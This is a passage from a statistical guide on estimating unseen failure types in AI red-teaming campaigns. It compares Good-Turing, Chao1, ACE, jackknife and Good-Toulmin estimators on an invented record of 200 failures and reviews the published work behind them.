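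A better formula can't do much about this. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error below about 0.25/n, which at 200 failures is a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points. *The Efficiency of Good's Nonparametric Coverage Estimator* (Esty, 1986) compares the Good-Turing estimate with the best estimator for someone who knows that all types are equally common. Even when they are, the Good-Turing estimate is more than 85% as efficient in large samples. A team with that knowledge would still need roughly 170 failures or more to match the precision that Good-Turing gets from 200.

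None of these intervals accounts for misclassified failures. If six of the 18 singletons actually belong to common types, the estimate is 6% and Esty's interval is 1% to 11%. A team that can't determine the types of those six failures should report something like 1% to 15%.

### Low bias does not mean low error

A single Good-Turing estimate can be inaccurate, even though statisticians often praise the method for its low bias. Bias is the average error over many repetitions, in which estimates that are too high cancel those that are too low, but a red team usually runs only one campaign. In the invented record, the bias is about 0.04 points and the typical error is 2.8 points, about 70 times as large.

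An experiment by two software-testing researchers illustrates the difference. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, worked out the expected missing mass exactly in terms of the expected frequency counts:

expected missing mass = E(f1)/n − E(f2)/C(n,2) + E(f3)/C(n,3) − ... ± Σ pᵢⁿ⁺¹

Here E means expected value, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k failures out of n. A team can estimate every part of the formula from its counts except the final sum, which is tiny. If the invented team's most common type really makes up 21% of all failures, the final sum has more than 130 zeros after the decimal point before its first nonzero digit. Putting the observed counts into the rest of the formula therefore gives an estimate with almost no bias.

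In Lee and Böhme's simulations, this estimator's bias was thousands of orders of magnitude smaller than Good-Turing's, but its mean squared error was about the same. Nearly all the error comes from chance variation in the counts, which subtracting the bias does not change. For the invented campaign, the estimator gives 9.00% − 0.04% + 0.0004% and so on, or 8.96%, the same as the Chao-Jost refinement.

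An estimator can even have low bias without using the data. Ohannessian and Dahleh studied the guess 1/n, which is the same whatever types of failure the team finds. They proved that if the probabilities of the rarest types fall off quickly enough, this guess performs as well as Good-Turing in the long run. Any finite list of types meets the condition, because every type eventually turns up. The result is about the long run, though. For 200 failures the guess is 0.5%, which implies about one singleton, but the invented team has 18.

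The Good-Turing estimate is useful when there is a long tail of rare types. For example, if the probability of the i-th most common type is proportional to 1/i², the missing mass shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so a team would need about four times as many failures to halve it. No constant guess works for all such tails, so the team has to estimate the missing mass from its counts.

### When the formula gives 100% or zero

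If every failure is a singleton, f1/n is 1 and the estimated sample coverage is zero. Real data can come close to this. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target* (Erdem, 2026) reports 98 distinct attack paths in 100 runs by one AI model, so either 96 paths occurred once and two occurred twice, or 97 occurred once and one occurred three times. If each path counted as a type, the estimated missing mass would be 96% or 97%.

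Such a figure supports the conclusion that the next run will almost certainly take a new path. It barely narrows down how many paths there are, since a thousand and a million would both be consistent with it. A red team that gets a result like this should also check whether it has defined its types so finely that hardly any two failures could match.

Esty's interval is not useful when nearly all the observed failure types are singletons. With 96 singletons and two doubletons, it extends above 100%, and with only singletons, its width is zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. *Confidence Intervals for the Coverage of Low Coverage Samples* (Esty, 1982) provides separate intervals for samples like these.

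At the other extreme, a record without singletons gives an estimated missing mass of zero, which is not believable as a literal value. Suppose that a system has 40 equally common failure types and a team records 200 failures. About a quarter of such campaigns will have no singletons. In about a quarter of those, at least one type will still be missing, so the next failure will have at least a 2.5% chance of being new, although the formula gives zero. If there are no doubletons either, Esty's interval again has zero width. The team can fairly say that its list looks nearly complete for this way of testing, but it should not report the chance of a new type as 0%.

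If a team finds no failures, the Good-Turing estimate per failure is 0/0, which is undefined, but the team can still put an upper limit on the chance p that an attempt fails. The probability of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 5,000 attempts without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.06% of such attempts would fail. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

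The limit applies to failures that the judge would recognize. If the judge catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

The rule of three also works for a single type named in advance. If the invented team had planned to look for leaked passwords and found none among its 200 failures, it could say that leaked passwords make up less than 1.5% of the failures its testing produces. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the same argument in a proof to bound how common "I don't know" answers can be in training data if none has appeared in the sample.

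Applying the rule to all unseen types together would be a mistake, because the team can tell which types are unseen only after looking at the data. By definition, no sample contains an unseen type, so the rule would put the unseen types' combined share below 1.5% for every record of 200 failures, including one with 200 singletons. The rule is safe when there are no failures at all, because the team knew before it started that it would be counting failures of any kind.

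### Newer estimators

Lee and Böhme's formula has many equivalent forms, and each gives a different estimator. They wrote a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidate solutions and keeps the best, to search for the estimator with the smallest mean squared error on a given sample. A search takes about seven minutes on average.

They tested it on six simulated populations with 200 types each, ranging from equally common types to very uneven ones:

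| Sample size | Average mean squared error, relative to Good-Turing | Runs in which the new estimator did better |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 88% |
| 200 | 77% | 96% |
| 400 | 84% | 96% |

Cutting the mean squared error to 80% of its value cuts the typical error only to about 89%, since 0.89² is about 0.8. Esty's plus or minus 5.6 points would become about 5.0, the same effect as collecting 250 failures instead of 200.

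The method did worst where a red team is most likely to need it. In the most uneven population, with samples of 100, its average error was 103% of Good-Turing's, although the median was 85%. Lee and Böhme suggest that the search overfits. It evaluates candidates using estimates of the true probabilities, which it builds from the Good-Turing estimate and Chao's estimate of the number of unseen types. If those two estimates are poor, the search optimizes for the wrong population.

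An estimator that the search found for one population could also do badly on another, so a team can't reuse the one from its last campaign. Many of the candidate estimators use counts from the first part of the sample as well as from the whole, so the order of the failures affects the estimate. This is harmless if the failures are independent, but not if the attackers were learning as they went.

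Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) propose a correction for small samples in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*. They call an estimate fragile when singletons make up a large part of what has been observed, because a few chance events could then change the estimate greatly. Their method moves the estimate towards one half, which they regard as the least committed value, and does so more strongly when fragility is high.

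The method converts the estimate M to log-odds, ln(M/(1 − M)), which are zero when M is one half, and multiplies them by α/(1 + α), where α = 100·e^(−F). F is the fragility, the share of the observed types' total probability that belongs to singletons. Because F lies between 0 and 1, the multiplier is always between 0.974 and 0.990. The invented team's 9% would become between 9.2% and 9.5%, depending on F, a small change compared with an interval of 3% to 15%.

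Vipulanandan and colleagues ran 360 experiments on simulated populations, Shakespeare's works and Google's word counts, with samples of 25 to 1,000 in the simulations. They scored each method on a combination of average error and the spread of errors. For the missing mass in the simulated populations, the new method roughly matched Good-Turing, though Good-Turing sometimes scored better when a few common types dominated. The new method did better on the two collections of text. Its multiplier is so close to one that it was unlikely to do much better or worse than Good-Turing.

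The correction also doesn't change estimates of 0% or 100%. Their log-odds are infinite and stay infinite when multiplied by 0.98, so a record with no singletons still gives an estimate of zero. There is also no obvious reason to pull the other estimates toward 50%. A team that has recorded 200 failures of 40 types has good grounds to think that the chance that the next failure is of a new type is well below 50%, and even stronger grounds to think this about the chance that the next attempt produces a new type.

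For a campaign of a few hundred failures, both methods change the estimate by less than a few mistakes in sorting failures into types would. The plain estimate with Esty's interval is easier to check, and a team would do better to use the extra time to reread its singletons.

### Types seen too few times

A failure type that a team has seen once or twice may be almost as troublesome as one it has never seen, because one or two examples are seldom enough to test a fix. By the Good-Turing method, the chance that the next failure is of a type seen exactly k times so far is approximately (k + 1)·fₖ₊₁/n, where fₖ₊₁ is the number of types seen k + 1 times. With k = 0 this is the usual f₁/n, which is 9% for the invented team. With k = 1 it is 2·f₂/n, or 8%. The chance that the team's next failure is of a type seen at most once is the sum, 17%.

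*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies this idea to machine-learning datasets. Blind-spot mass is the total probability of situations that occur fewer than τ times in a dataset, where τ is the number of examples needed for reliable performance. When τ = 1, blind-spot mass is the same as the missing mass.

Pal and colleagues computed the blind-spot mass for motion data from wearable devices, where a situation combined an activity with details such as sensor tilt and movement intensity. They also computed it for 275 hospital admissions, grouped by diagnosis code. With τ = 5, it was 94.9% in both datasets, and they take the agreement as evidence that the problem is general.

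The agreement is weak evidence, because the result depends on how finely the situations are divided. In a public dataset of physical activities, the blind-spot mass rose each time added detail increased the number of situations, first from 14 to 44 and then to 78. With enough detail, any dataset would reach 95%, just as a red team can raise its missing mass by splitting its failure types.

The paper also presents the measure as a Good-Turing method, but its reported results use a simpler calculation, in which the probability of each situation is its share of the dataset, so a situation that never occurred has a probability of zero. For the invented campaign, this calculation gives 0% for τ = 1 and 9% for τ = 2, compared with 9% and 17% from Good-Turing. In general, its result for τ equals the Good-Turing result for τ − 1, so it understates the blind-spot mass whenever some type has been seen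 exactly τ times. A team that borrows the measure should use the Good-Turing version.

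## Estimating how many types are still unseen

For the invented team, the chance that the next failure is of a new type is about 9%. To convert this missing mass into a number of unseen types, the team has to estimate how common the average unseen type is.

Anne Chao published the standard method, which ecologists call Chao1, in 1984. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, recall that hardly anyone in other fields used it for a decade, until a 1994 paper on biodiversity gave it that name. A related method, Chao2, makes the same kind of estimate from incidence data. The earlier total of about 60 for the invented campaign comes from Chao1.

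### Deriving the estimate

By the Good-Turing method, the chance that the next failure is of a type seen exactly once so far is 2·f2/n, or 8%. The team has 18 such types, so the average singleton has a probability of about 0.44%. An unseen type should be no more common than that on average, because it has turned up even less often. If the unseen types share 9% and average at most 0.44% each, there must be at least 9/0.44, or about 20, of them. In symbols,

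(f1/n) ÷ [2·f2/(n·f1)] = f1²/(2·f2)

This is the argument in Chao, Chiu and colleagues (2017), in *Deciphering the enigma of undetected species, phylogenetic, and functional diversity*. Chao's original proof is more rigorous and uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which for any two lists of numbers aᵢ and bᵢ gives (Σ aᵢbᵢ)² ≤ Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ². Let aᵢ² be (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ and bᵢ² be pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻². Their product is the square of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, so

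[Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹]² ≤ Σ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ · Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻²

All three sums are familiar. The one in square brackets is the expected number of singletons divided by n. The first on the right is the expected number of unseen types, f0. The last is the expected number of doubletons divided by n(n − 1)/2. Substituting them and rearranging gives

E(f0) ≥ [(n − 1)/n] · E(f1)² / (2·E(f2))

The team then replaces the expected counts with its observed ones, which gives 0.995 × 18²/16 = 20.1. The factor (n − 1)/n hardly matters with 200 failures, and many people leave it out.

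The proof assumes independent failures and fixed probabilities, but no particular pattern of common and rare types. Similar bounds use other frequency counts. One that uses f1, f2 and f3 gives only about 10 unseen types for the invented record. Chao and Colwell report a proof that the bound that uses f1 and f2 is the highest in this family for a broad class of models.

The inequality applies to expected values, so it doesn't guarantee that the estimate from a particular campaign is below the true value. If a campaign happens to find many singletons and few doubletons, its estimate can be far too high.

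### Two systems with the same record

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if all types are equally common. In the earlier example, where types A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected number of unseen types after five failures is 0.77, but the bound is 0.38. With three equally common types, both are 0.40.

Failure types are never all equally common, but the condition can be relaxed a good deal. A type that makes up a fifth of all failures will almost always appear more than twice in a sample of 200, so it adds almost nothing to the expected numbers of unseen types, singletons and doubletons. Chao and Colwell conclude that the estimate is nearly unbiased if the rare types are about equally likely, however much the common ones vary.

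The invented team can't tell whether its system meets this condition. Suppose that one system has 60 failure types: six common ones, five with a probability of 2% each, and 49 with 0.44% each. Another has 100 types: six common ones, 24 with 1% each, and 70 with 0.1% each. In both, the six common types account for a little over two thirds of the failures. After 200 failures, the expected results are:

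| | System with 60 types | System with 100 types | Invented team's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types seen | 40 | 39 | 40 |
| Singletons | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Doubletons | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Chao's estimate of unseen types | 19 | 21 | 20 |
| Types actually unseen | 20 | 61 | unknown |

Chao's estimate is right for the first system but misses two thirds of the unseen types in the second. The 70 rarest types in the second system together contribute about 11 singletons but only one doubleton. Most of the doubletons come from the 24 types at 1%, so the average singleton looks more common than the average unseen type is. Uneven probabilities among the rare types always lower the bound.

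The missing mass is about 9% in both systems, and the Good-Turing estimate gets it right both times.

### Few doubletons

The estimate has f2 in the denominator, so it is undefined without doubletons and unstable with only a few. A bias-corrected form avoids the division by zero:

unseen types ≈ [(n − 1)/n] · f1(f1 − 1) / [2(f2 + 1)]

For the invented team, this is 0.995 × 18 × 17/18, or about 17 unseen types and a total of 57. The difference of three types is small here, but it would grow if the same 18 singletons came with fewer doubletons:

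| Doubletons | Original form: unseen types | Bias-corrected form: unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 17 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 81 | 51 |
| 1 | 161 | 76 |
| 0 | undefined | 152 |

Schmitz and Rahmann point out that deriving the corrected form requires extra assumptions, including that all species are equally common. The corrected form is still the safer choice when doubletons are scarce, mainly because it varies less. Neither form is very useful with only one or two doubletons, since one more repeat could halve the estimate.

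### The interval from 46 to 103

Chao and Colwell give a variance formula for Chao2, which also works for Chao1 with failures in place of sampling units. Leaving out the factors of (n − 1)/n, it simplifies to

(standard error ÷ estimate of unseen types)² ≈ 1/f2 + 4/f1 + 2·f2/f1²

For the invented record, this is 0.125 + 0.222 + 0.049 = 0.397. The standard error is therefore 63% of the estimate, or almost 13 types. The total number of failures isn't in the formula, so a long campaign with few singletons and doubletons still gives an imprecise result. To reduce the standard error to 25% of the estimate with the same ratio of singletons to doubletons, the team would need about six times as many of each.

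An interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors would run from −5 to 45 unseen types. A negative number of types is impossible, and the estimate is more likely to be much too high than much too low. The usual interval therefore treats the logarithm of the number of unseen types as normally distributed. The analyst computes a factor

R = exp(1.96 · √ln(1 + 0.397)) = 3.1

and divides and multiplies the estimate by it. That gives 6.5 and 62.6 unseen types, so the 95% interval for the total runs from about 46 to 103. The lower end can never fall below the observed count.

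The interval measures how far chance variation in f1 and f2 could move the lower bound. It does not account for the gap between the bound and the true number of types, which was 40 in the second system above. Its upper end is therefore not a limit on the number of types, and no finite sample can rule out a larger number of very rare ones. The interval also does not account for sorting mistakes. Correcting six false singletons would lower the total to 43 and move the interval to between 36 and 67.

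### The jackknife

The jackknife, a general technique for reducing bias, is another way to estimate the total from the same counts. *Jackknife Estimator of Species Richness with S-PLUS* lists the jackknife's simple formula for species richness as an advantage.

The method leaves out one failure at a time and recounts the types. The count falls by one if the missing failure was a singleton and otherwise stays the same, so on average it falls by f1/n, or 0.09 for the invented team. The first-order jackknife assumes that the number of types still missing is proportional to 1/n. Under that assumption, a drop of f1/n between 200 failures and 199 implies that about f1 types are missing at 200, so

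first-order total = observed count + f1 = 40 + 18 = 58

The second-order jackknife leaves out two failures at a time and allows the shortfall to have a part that shrinks as 1/n². Its total is

second-order total = observed count + 2·f1 − f2 = 40 + 36 − 8 = 68

There is no strong reason for the shortfall to follow either pattern. If all the rare types are equally likely, the first-order jackknife is right only when each has an expected count of about one, because the number of unseen types then equals the number of singletons. The estimate is too high with longer testing and too low with shorter testing. For 40 equally common types and 200 failures, the jackknife adds an average of 1.3 types, when an average of only 0.25 are missing.

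The jackknife is also limited by the observed count. The first-order total is never more than twice that count, and the second-order total never more than three times, because a list can't contain more singletons than types. If a red team has found a tenth of the types, the two estimates can't exceed 20% and 30% of the true total. However, the jackknife doesn't divide by f2, so its estimate doesn't become extremely large when doubletons are scarce.

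### ACE and its cutoff

The abundance-based coverage estimator, or ACE, uses more of the record. It first separates the types into rare ones, usually those seen ten times or fewer, and abundant ones. The invented team found five abundant types and 35 rare ones, and the rare types account for 71 failures.

ACE then works out the sample coverage among rare types only, which is 1 − 18/71, or 75%. If all the rare types were equally common, the 35 seen would be about 75% of them, and the total number of rare types would be 35/0.75, or 46.9. A second step adds types because the rare ones aren't equally common. It estimates a squared coefficient of variation, which measures how much their probabilities differ, from how often pairs of failures share a type:

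46.9 × [Σ k(k − 1)·fₖ] / (71 × 70) − 1 = 46.9 × 172/4,970 − 1 = 0.62

Multiplying this by f1 and dividing by the coverage gives 0.62 × 18/0.75, or 15 more types. The total is 5 + 46.9 + 15.0, or about 67.

The unevenness correction is in principle an advantage over Chao1, but it relies on the unevenness among the types already seen. The correction also depends heavily on the cutoff, as Schmitz and Rahmann warn. One of the invented team's types occurred exactly ten times and supplies 90 of the 172 in the formula. A cutoff of nine would count that type as abundant and lower the estimated total from 67 to 56, while a cutoff of 14 would raise it to 79. Nothing about the assistant's failures makes ten a better cutoff than nine, so a team that reports ACE should choose the cutoff before it looks at the data.

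### Attempts to raise the bound

Since Chao's estimate tends to be too low, statisticians have tried to estimate how much too low. The improved version, iChao1, uses f3 and f4 to add

[(n − 3)/(4n)] · (f3/f4) · max(f1 − [(n − 3)/(2(n − 1))] · f2·f3/f4, 0)

which comes to 4.7 types for the invented record and a total of about 65. The result is still a lower bound. In the system with 100 types, this correction would recover about five of the 40 types that Chao1 leaves out.

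Another formula, by Lanumteang and Böhning, adds 3·f1³·f3/(4·f2³) types to the count. It assumes that the rates at which types occur follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves that Fisher also used. For the invented team, it gives an estimate of 83 types, 43 of them unseen. One more doubleton would lower the unseen estimate to 30, and one fewer would raise it to 64. When Schmitz and Rahmann applied the formula to immune-cell data, its estimates were far above those of every other method.

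The estimates for the invented record compare as follows:

| Method | Total | Main assumption about unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| Observed count ÷ sample coverage | 44 | As common on average as the seen types |
| Chao1, bias-corrected | 57 | Rare types about equally likely |
| First-order jackknife | 58 | Shortfall proportional to 1/n |
| Chao1 | 60 | As common on average as singletons; otherwise a lower bound |
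| iChao1 | 65 | Rarer than singletons, by an amount that f3 and f4 reveal |
| ACE, cutoff 10 | 67 | As uneven as the rare types already seen |
| Second-order jackknife | 68 | Shortfall combines 1/n and 1/n² |
| Lanumteang and Böhning | 83 | Rates follow a gamma distribution |

The agreement among several methods on a total of about 60 to 70 is weaker support than it looks, because they all depend on the same 18 singletons. With the expected counts from the system with 100 types, the two jackknives would give 57 and 68, and Chao1 would give 60. These estimates would agree just as well, but all would be far too low.

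### Coverage of 91% with a third of the types missing

If Chao's estimate is right, the team has found only 40 of 60 types, even though its sample coverage is 91%. Like Shakespeare's unused words, the missing types are rare. They average about 0.45% of failures each, compared with 2.3% for the types on the list. If a report gives only the coverage figure, readers may wrongly conclude that the team has found nine in ten types.

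The formula in the first row of the table makes this mistake. It divides 40 by 0.91 to get 44, as if the team had found 91% of the types. That would be correct only if the unseen types were as common on average as the seen ones, but in nearly every real sample they are rarer.

Researchers now use the formula for language models. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same question ten times, group answers with the same meaning, and estimate how many different meanings the model could produce. They define coverage as the fraction of all categories observed but estimate it with Good-Turing, which estimates the total probability of the observed categories. Their final method takes the larger of two estimates of the number of meanings, one based on Good-Turing and the other on how similar the answers are.

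McCabe and colleagues wanted to estimate the entropy of the answers, a measure of how unpredictable the model is, and their method had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. But entropy depends mostly on the common meanings, and they couldn't check their count of meanings directly because nobody knows the true number for a given prompt. Their results are therefore not evidence that dividing by coverage gives a good count of types.

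### Fifteen answers about oil producers

Vipulanandan and colleagues give a small example of the same contrast. They asked an open-weight language model fifteen times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The answers had six different meanings. Saudi Arabia came up eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each, so f1 = 3 and f2 = 2.

The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is 3/15, or 0.20. This is very close to the true value in the paper's model, 0.21, which comes from 21 unseen meanings with a probability of 0.01 each. Chao's estimate of the number of unseen meanings is 3²/(2 × 2), or 2.25, and ACE gives 5.8, both far below 21.

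Chao's estimate fails here because its derivation assumes that unseen meanings are about as probable as those seen once. In the model, the three meanings seen once have probabilities of 13% to 15%, while each unseen meaning has 1%. If the missing probability of 0.21 had been split among three meanings at 7% each, the estimate of 2.25 would have been good. The figure of 21 unseen meanings is a modelling choice, and fifteen answers contain almost no information about whether it is right.

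Vipulanandan and colleagues nevertheless list both estimates as too high. They compare them with the number of new meanings to expect in five further answers, which is 21 × (1 − 0.99⁵), or 1.03. As they acknowledge, Chao1 and ACE instead estimate how many types are missing altogether. Their 360 experiments have the same mismatch, because they score every method on new types in a further sample 3% to 10% as large as the first. The poor scores of Chao1 and ACE in those experiments are therefore not evidence that the two methods overestimate richness.

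### How far short the estimates fall

The bias depends on the sample size and on how much the types differ in probability. The table below shows Chao1 applied to the expected counts from three hypothetical systems, each with 100 failure types. In the second system, the probability of the i-th most common type is proportional to 1/i, which is roughly how word frequencies behave in a text. In the third, it is proportional to 1/i². Each cell gives the number of types seen, followed by the Chao1 estimate of the total.

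| Failures | Equally common | Proportional to 1/i | Proportional to 1/i² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39, then 100 | 27, then 63 | 9, then 18 |
| 200 | 87, then 100 | 60, then 90 | 18, then 33 |
| 1,000 | 100, then 100 | 96, then 100 | 37, then 61 |

Chao's estimate is closer to the true number of types than the raw count is whenever that count is too low. For the middle pattern, the estimate is within 10% of the true number after 200 failures. For the steepest pattern, it is still 39% too low after an average of ten failures per type. After 200 failures from that system, sample coverage would be about 96%, even though 82 of the 100 types would still be unseen.

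Larger simulations show the same tendency. Schmitz and Rahmann created nine populations, each with 100,000 individuals and 10,000 species, and drew samples containing between 1% and 90% of the individuals. Chao1 and ACE were accurate when the species were equally common or followed certain mildly uneven patterns. Their estimates were too low for the more uneven populations, but they were still among the most accurate methods. The worst underestimates came from samples of 1% to 5%, which contain only 1,000 to 5,000 individuals. More elaborate methods often erred in both directions, and their estimates varied widely between samples from the same population.

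Schmitz and Rahmann also found an exception to the lower bound. In one population made up of two groups of species, Chao1 and ACE overestimated the number of species once the sample contained more than 40% of all individuals. This probably matters less for red teams, because a sample that large uses up much of a finite population, whereas a tester can trigger the same failure repeatedly.

The tests on real data used small samples from large datasets and treated the number of species in the full dataset as the true total. With gut bacteria from chickens, every method but one underestimated the number of species when the sample contained less than 10% of the data. The exception, RichnEst, gave widely varying estimates at those sizes, and it requires the size of the whole population, which a red team doesn't have. Even these tests were easier than a real campaign, because the samples contained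 no misclassified individuals.

Earlier ecological studies did not identify a single best estimator. Brose, Martinez and Williams (2003), in *Estimating species richness*, compared nine estimators on simulated landscapes. They found that performance depended on how evenly abundances were spread, how intensively they sampled, and how many species there were. Especially important was the fraction of all species already found, which they call "sample coverage", although it isn't the coverage that Good defined. Choosing an estimator by this fraction is circular, because the fraction is what a red team wants to estimate.

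Foggo, Attrill and colleagues (2003) tested six methods on marine field data in *Estimating marine species richness*. No method was best throughout, and they judged Chao1 the best compromise. Chao1 is also a reasonable choice for a red team because it is easy to check by hand and the direction of its usual error is known. As Chao and colleagues argue, an accurate lower bound is more useful in practice than an inaccurate estimate of the total.

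### When the sample is too small

A sample can be too small to estimate the total reliably even when all types are equally common, which is the most favourable case. *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* describes an experiment in which a computer drew 100 numbers at random from 1 to 1,000, and repeated this five times in all. Dividing the observed count by the coverage gave totals of 664, 2,450, 1,200, 575 and 950. Chao1 can be computed from the same records and does no better, giving 616, 2,379, 1,143, 529 and 897. With 500 draws, the first method's totals were between 862 and 1,144.

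In the second of those samples, 100 draws gave 98 different numbers. Erdem's AI attacker also took 98 different paths in 100 runs. If two of those paths occurred twice, Chao1 gives about 2,400 paths. If one occurred three times and none occurred exactly twice, the bias-corrected form gives about 4,700. In the random-number experiment, the same number of distinct results came from 1,000 possibilities. When nearly every failure is a singleton, the estimate depends on one or two chance repeats, and the team should report only that the number of types is much larger than the observed count.

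A sample contains enough repeats to be useful only when its size is well above the square root of the number of types. With 1,000 equally common types, a team needs about 150 failures to expect ten doubletons. With four or fewer doubletons, the standard error is more than half the estimate of unseen types, however many singletons there are. These are minimum requirements and cover only chance variation.

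*SENECA (2026)*, a study of small samples that includes language-model answers, identifies a range of conditions in which the number of types has no consistent estimator, meaning one that approaches the true number as the data grow. Changing the formula can't solve the problem in that range.

Unevenness raises the requirement further. Chao1 can account for rare types only once they have begun to repeat, which means that their expected counts can't be far below one. For 200 failures, types with a probability of 0.1% have an expected count of 0.2, and most of them are invisible to the method. The two systems from earlier show what happens as testing continues:

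| Failures | Chao's total, system with 60 types | Chao's total, system with 100 types |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54 | 52 |
| 200 | 59 | 60 |
| 400 | 60 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 100 |

At 200 failures, the team could not tell the two systems apart by comparing their estimates with those from the first 100, because both had risen by similar amounts. Another 200 failures would probably reveal a difference, although chance variation in a single campaign could hide it. An estimate that keeps rising as failures are added suggests that the sample is still too small. A stable estimate is more reassuring, but there could still be a further group of types too rare to have been found more than once.

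The invented team has enough singletons and doubletons to report a lower bound, but not a precise one. It could write that it found 40 types and that Chao1 puts the total at about 60 or more, with a 95% interval for that bound of 46 to 103. The pilot test found ten types among 20 failures, with five singletons and three doubletons. Chao1 estimates that four more types are unseen, but the standard error is larger than that estimate. The pilot team should report its ten types as a minimum and keep testing before it estimates how many remain.

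## Forecasting further finds, and why the total cannot be capped

A manager who reads that the system probably has at least 60 failure types may ask, more practically, how many new types the invented team will find if it tests for as long again and collects about 200 more failures. This number is easier to estimate than the total because types too rare to turn up in those 200 failures hardly affect it.

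### The Good-Toulmin series

I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published an answer in 1956. Let t be the number of further failures divided by the number already collected, so that t = 1 means doubling the campaign. Let λᵢ = n·pᵢ be the number of times that type i turns up on average in the first campaign. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events at a steady rate, the first campaign misses type i with probability e^(−λᵢ), and the second finds it with probability 1 − e^(−tλᵢ). The chance that type i is a new find in the second campaign is the product of the two:

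e^(−λᵢ) · (1 − e^(−tλᵢ)) = e^(−λᵢ) · [tλᵢ − (tλᵢ)²/2! + (tλᵢ)³/3! − ...]

The probability that type i turns up exactly k times in the first campaign is e^(−λᵢ)·λᵢᵏ/k!. Each term on the right is therefore one of these probabilities times a power of t, and adding over all the types gives

expected new types = t·E(f1) − t²·E(f2) + t³·E(f3) − ...

The team then puts its observed counts into the series. For a single further failure, t is 1/n, and the series reduces to f1/n, the Good-Turing estimate. For a doubling of the sample, each type adds one to the forecast if it was seen an odd number of times and subtracts one if it was seen an even number of times. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) recounts the sum for Corbet's butterflies, 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, which forecasts 75 new species in another two years of trapping.

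The invented team's rare types contribute 18 − 8 + 5 − 3 = 12 to the forecast. Its six common types turned up 10, 14, 18, 25, 30 and 42 times. Each of the five even counts subtracts one and the odd count adds one, which lowers the forecast by four, to 8 new types.

Those last four are noise, because whether the most common type turned up 42 or 43 times is a matter of chance and has nothing to do with unseen types. Chance differences like this could have put the forecast anywhere from 6 to 18. The extrapolation formula of Chao, Gotelli and colleagues avoids the problem by using only f1, f2 and n. It assumes that the 20 unseen types from Chao's estimate share the missing mass equally, at about 0.45% each. Each then has a 59% chance of turning up in the next 200 failures, which gives a forecast of about 12 new types.

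In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) derives a prediction interval for the Good-Toulmin series. If the sample doubles from 200 failures to 400, the series forecasts 8 new types. The estimated variance is the number of types already observed plus the forecast, or 40 + 8 = 48. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √48, or about 14, which gives a range of 0 to 22 new types. The theorem holds for large samples, and 200 failures may not be enough. For 100 more failures, the common types barely affect the forecast, which is 7.4 plus or minus 6.9. Chao's method gives 7.2.

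A better formula could not narrow this uncertainty much in general. Eriksson proved that, in the worst case, the series has a typical error of √(2n) types when the sample is doubled, or 20 types for n = 200 failures, and that no method can get this error below √n, or about 14.

### Beyond a doubling

For 400 more failures, t is 2 and the forecast is minus 4.4 trillion new types. Almost all of that total comes from the term for the most common type, which is −2⁴².

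The series is still right on average over many repetitions of the campaign. The most common type might turn up 41 times in one repetition and add about 2 trillion to the estimate, 42 times in another and subtract about 4 trillion, and 43 times in a third and add about 9 trillion. Over enough repetitions these huge terms would cancel, but a team runs only one campaign, so its estimate can be off by trillions.

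Stopping the series early is an obvious remedy, but the result depends on where one stops. With t = 2, the invented record gives 36 new types after one term, 4 after two, 44 after three and −4 after four. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu proved that no fixed stopping point works for every population. Since the errors tend to alternate between too high and too low, they average over stopping points instead. Their recommended recipe draws the number of terms from a binomial distribution with

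k = ½·log₃(n·t²/(t − 1)), rounded up, and success probability 2/(t + 2)

For 200 failures and t = 2, k is 4 and the probability is one half. The weights for stopping after zero, one, two, three and four terms are therefore 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, and the smoothed forecast is

(1×0 + 4×36 + 6×4 + 4×44 − 1×4)/16 = 21

Efron and Thisted had used a version of this in 1976 to study Shakespeare's vocabulary, without proving that it worked. Their weights give a forecast of 20 for the invented record, and a third set, based on the Poisson distribution, gives 18.

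It helps to compare these forecasts with the two hypothetical systems from earlier, one with 60 failure types and one with 100, which produce nearly the same record after 200 failures:

| Further failures | Good-Toulmin series | Smoothed version | Chao's method | Average for the system with 60 types | Average for the system with 100 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | not needed | 7 | 7 | 7 |
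| 200 | 8 | not needed | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 400 | −4.4 trillion | 21 | 17 | 17 | 22 |
| 1,800 | about −10⁴⁰ | 44 | 20 | 20 | 51 |

The two systems differ by 40 types in total, but doubling the effort would reveal only one more type in one system than in the other. The forecasts start to matter, and to disagree, at ten times the original effort. There, the smoothed forecast of 44 is close to the larger system's 51 mostly by luck, since Eriksson's variance formula for weighted sums of this kind gives it a margin of plus or minus 108, before any allowance for bias. For 400 further failures, the margin is plus or minus 26.

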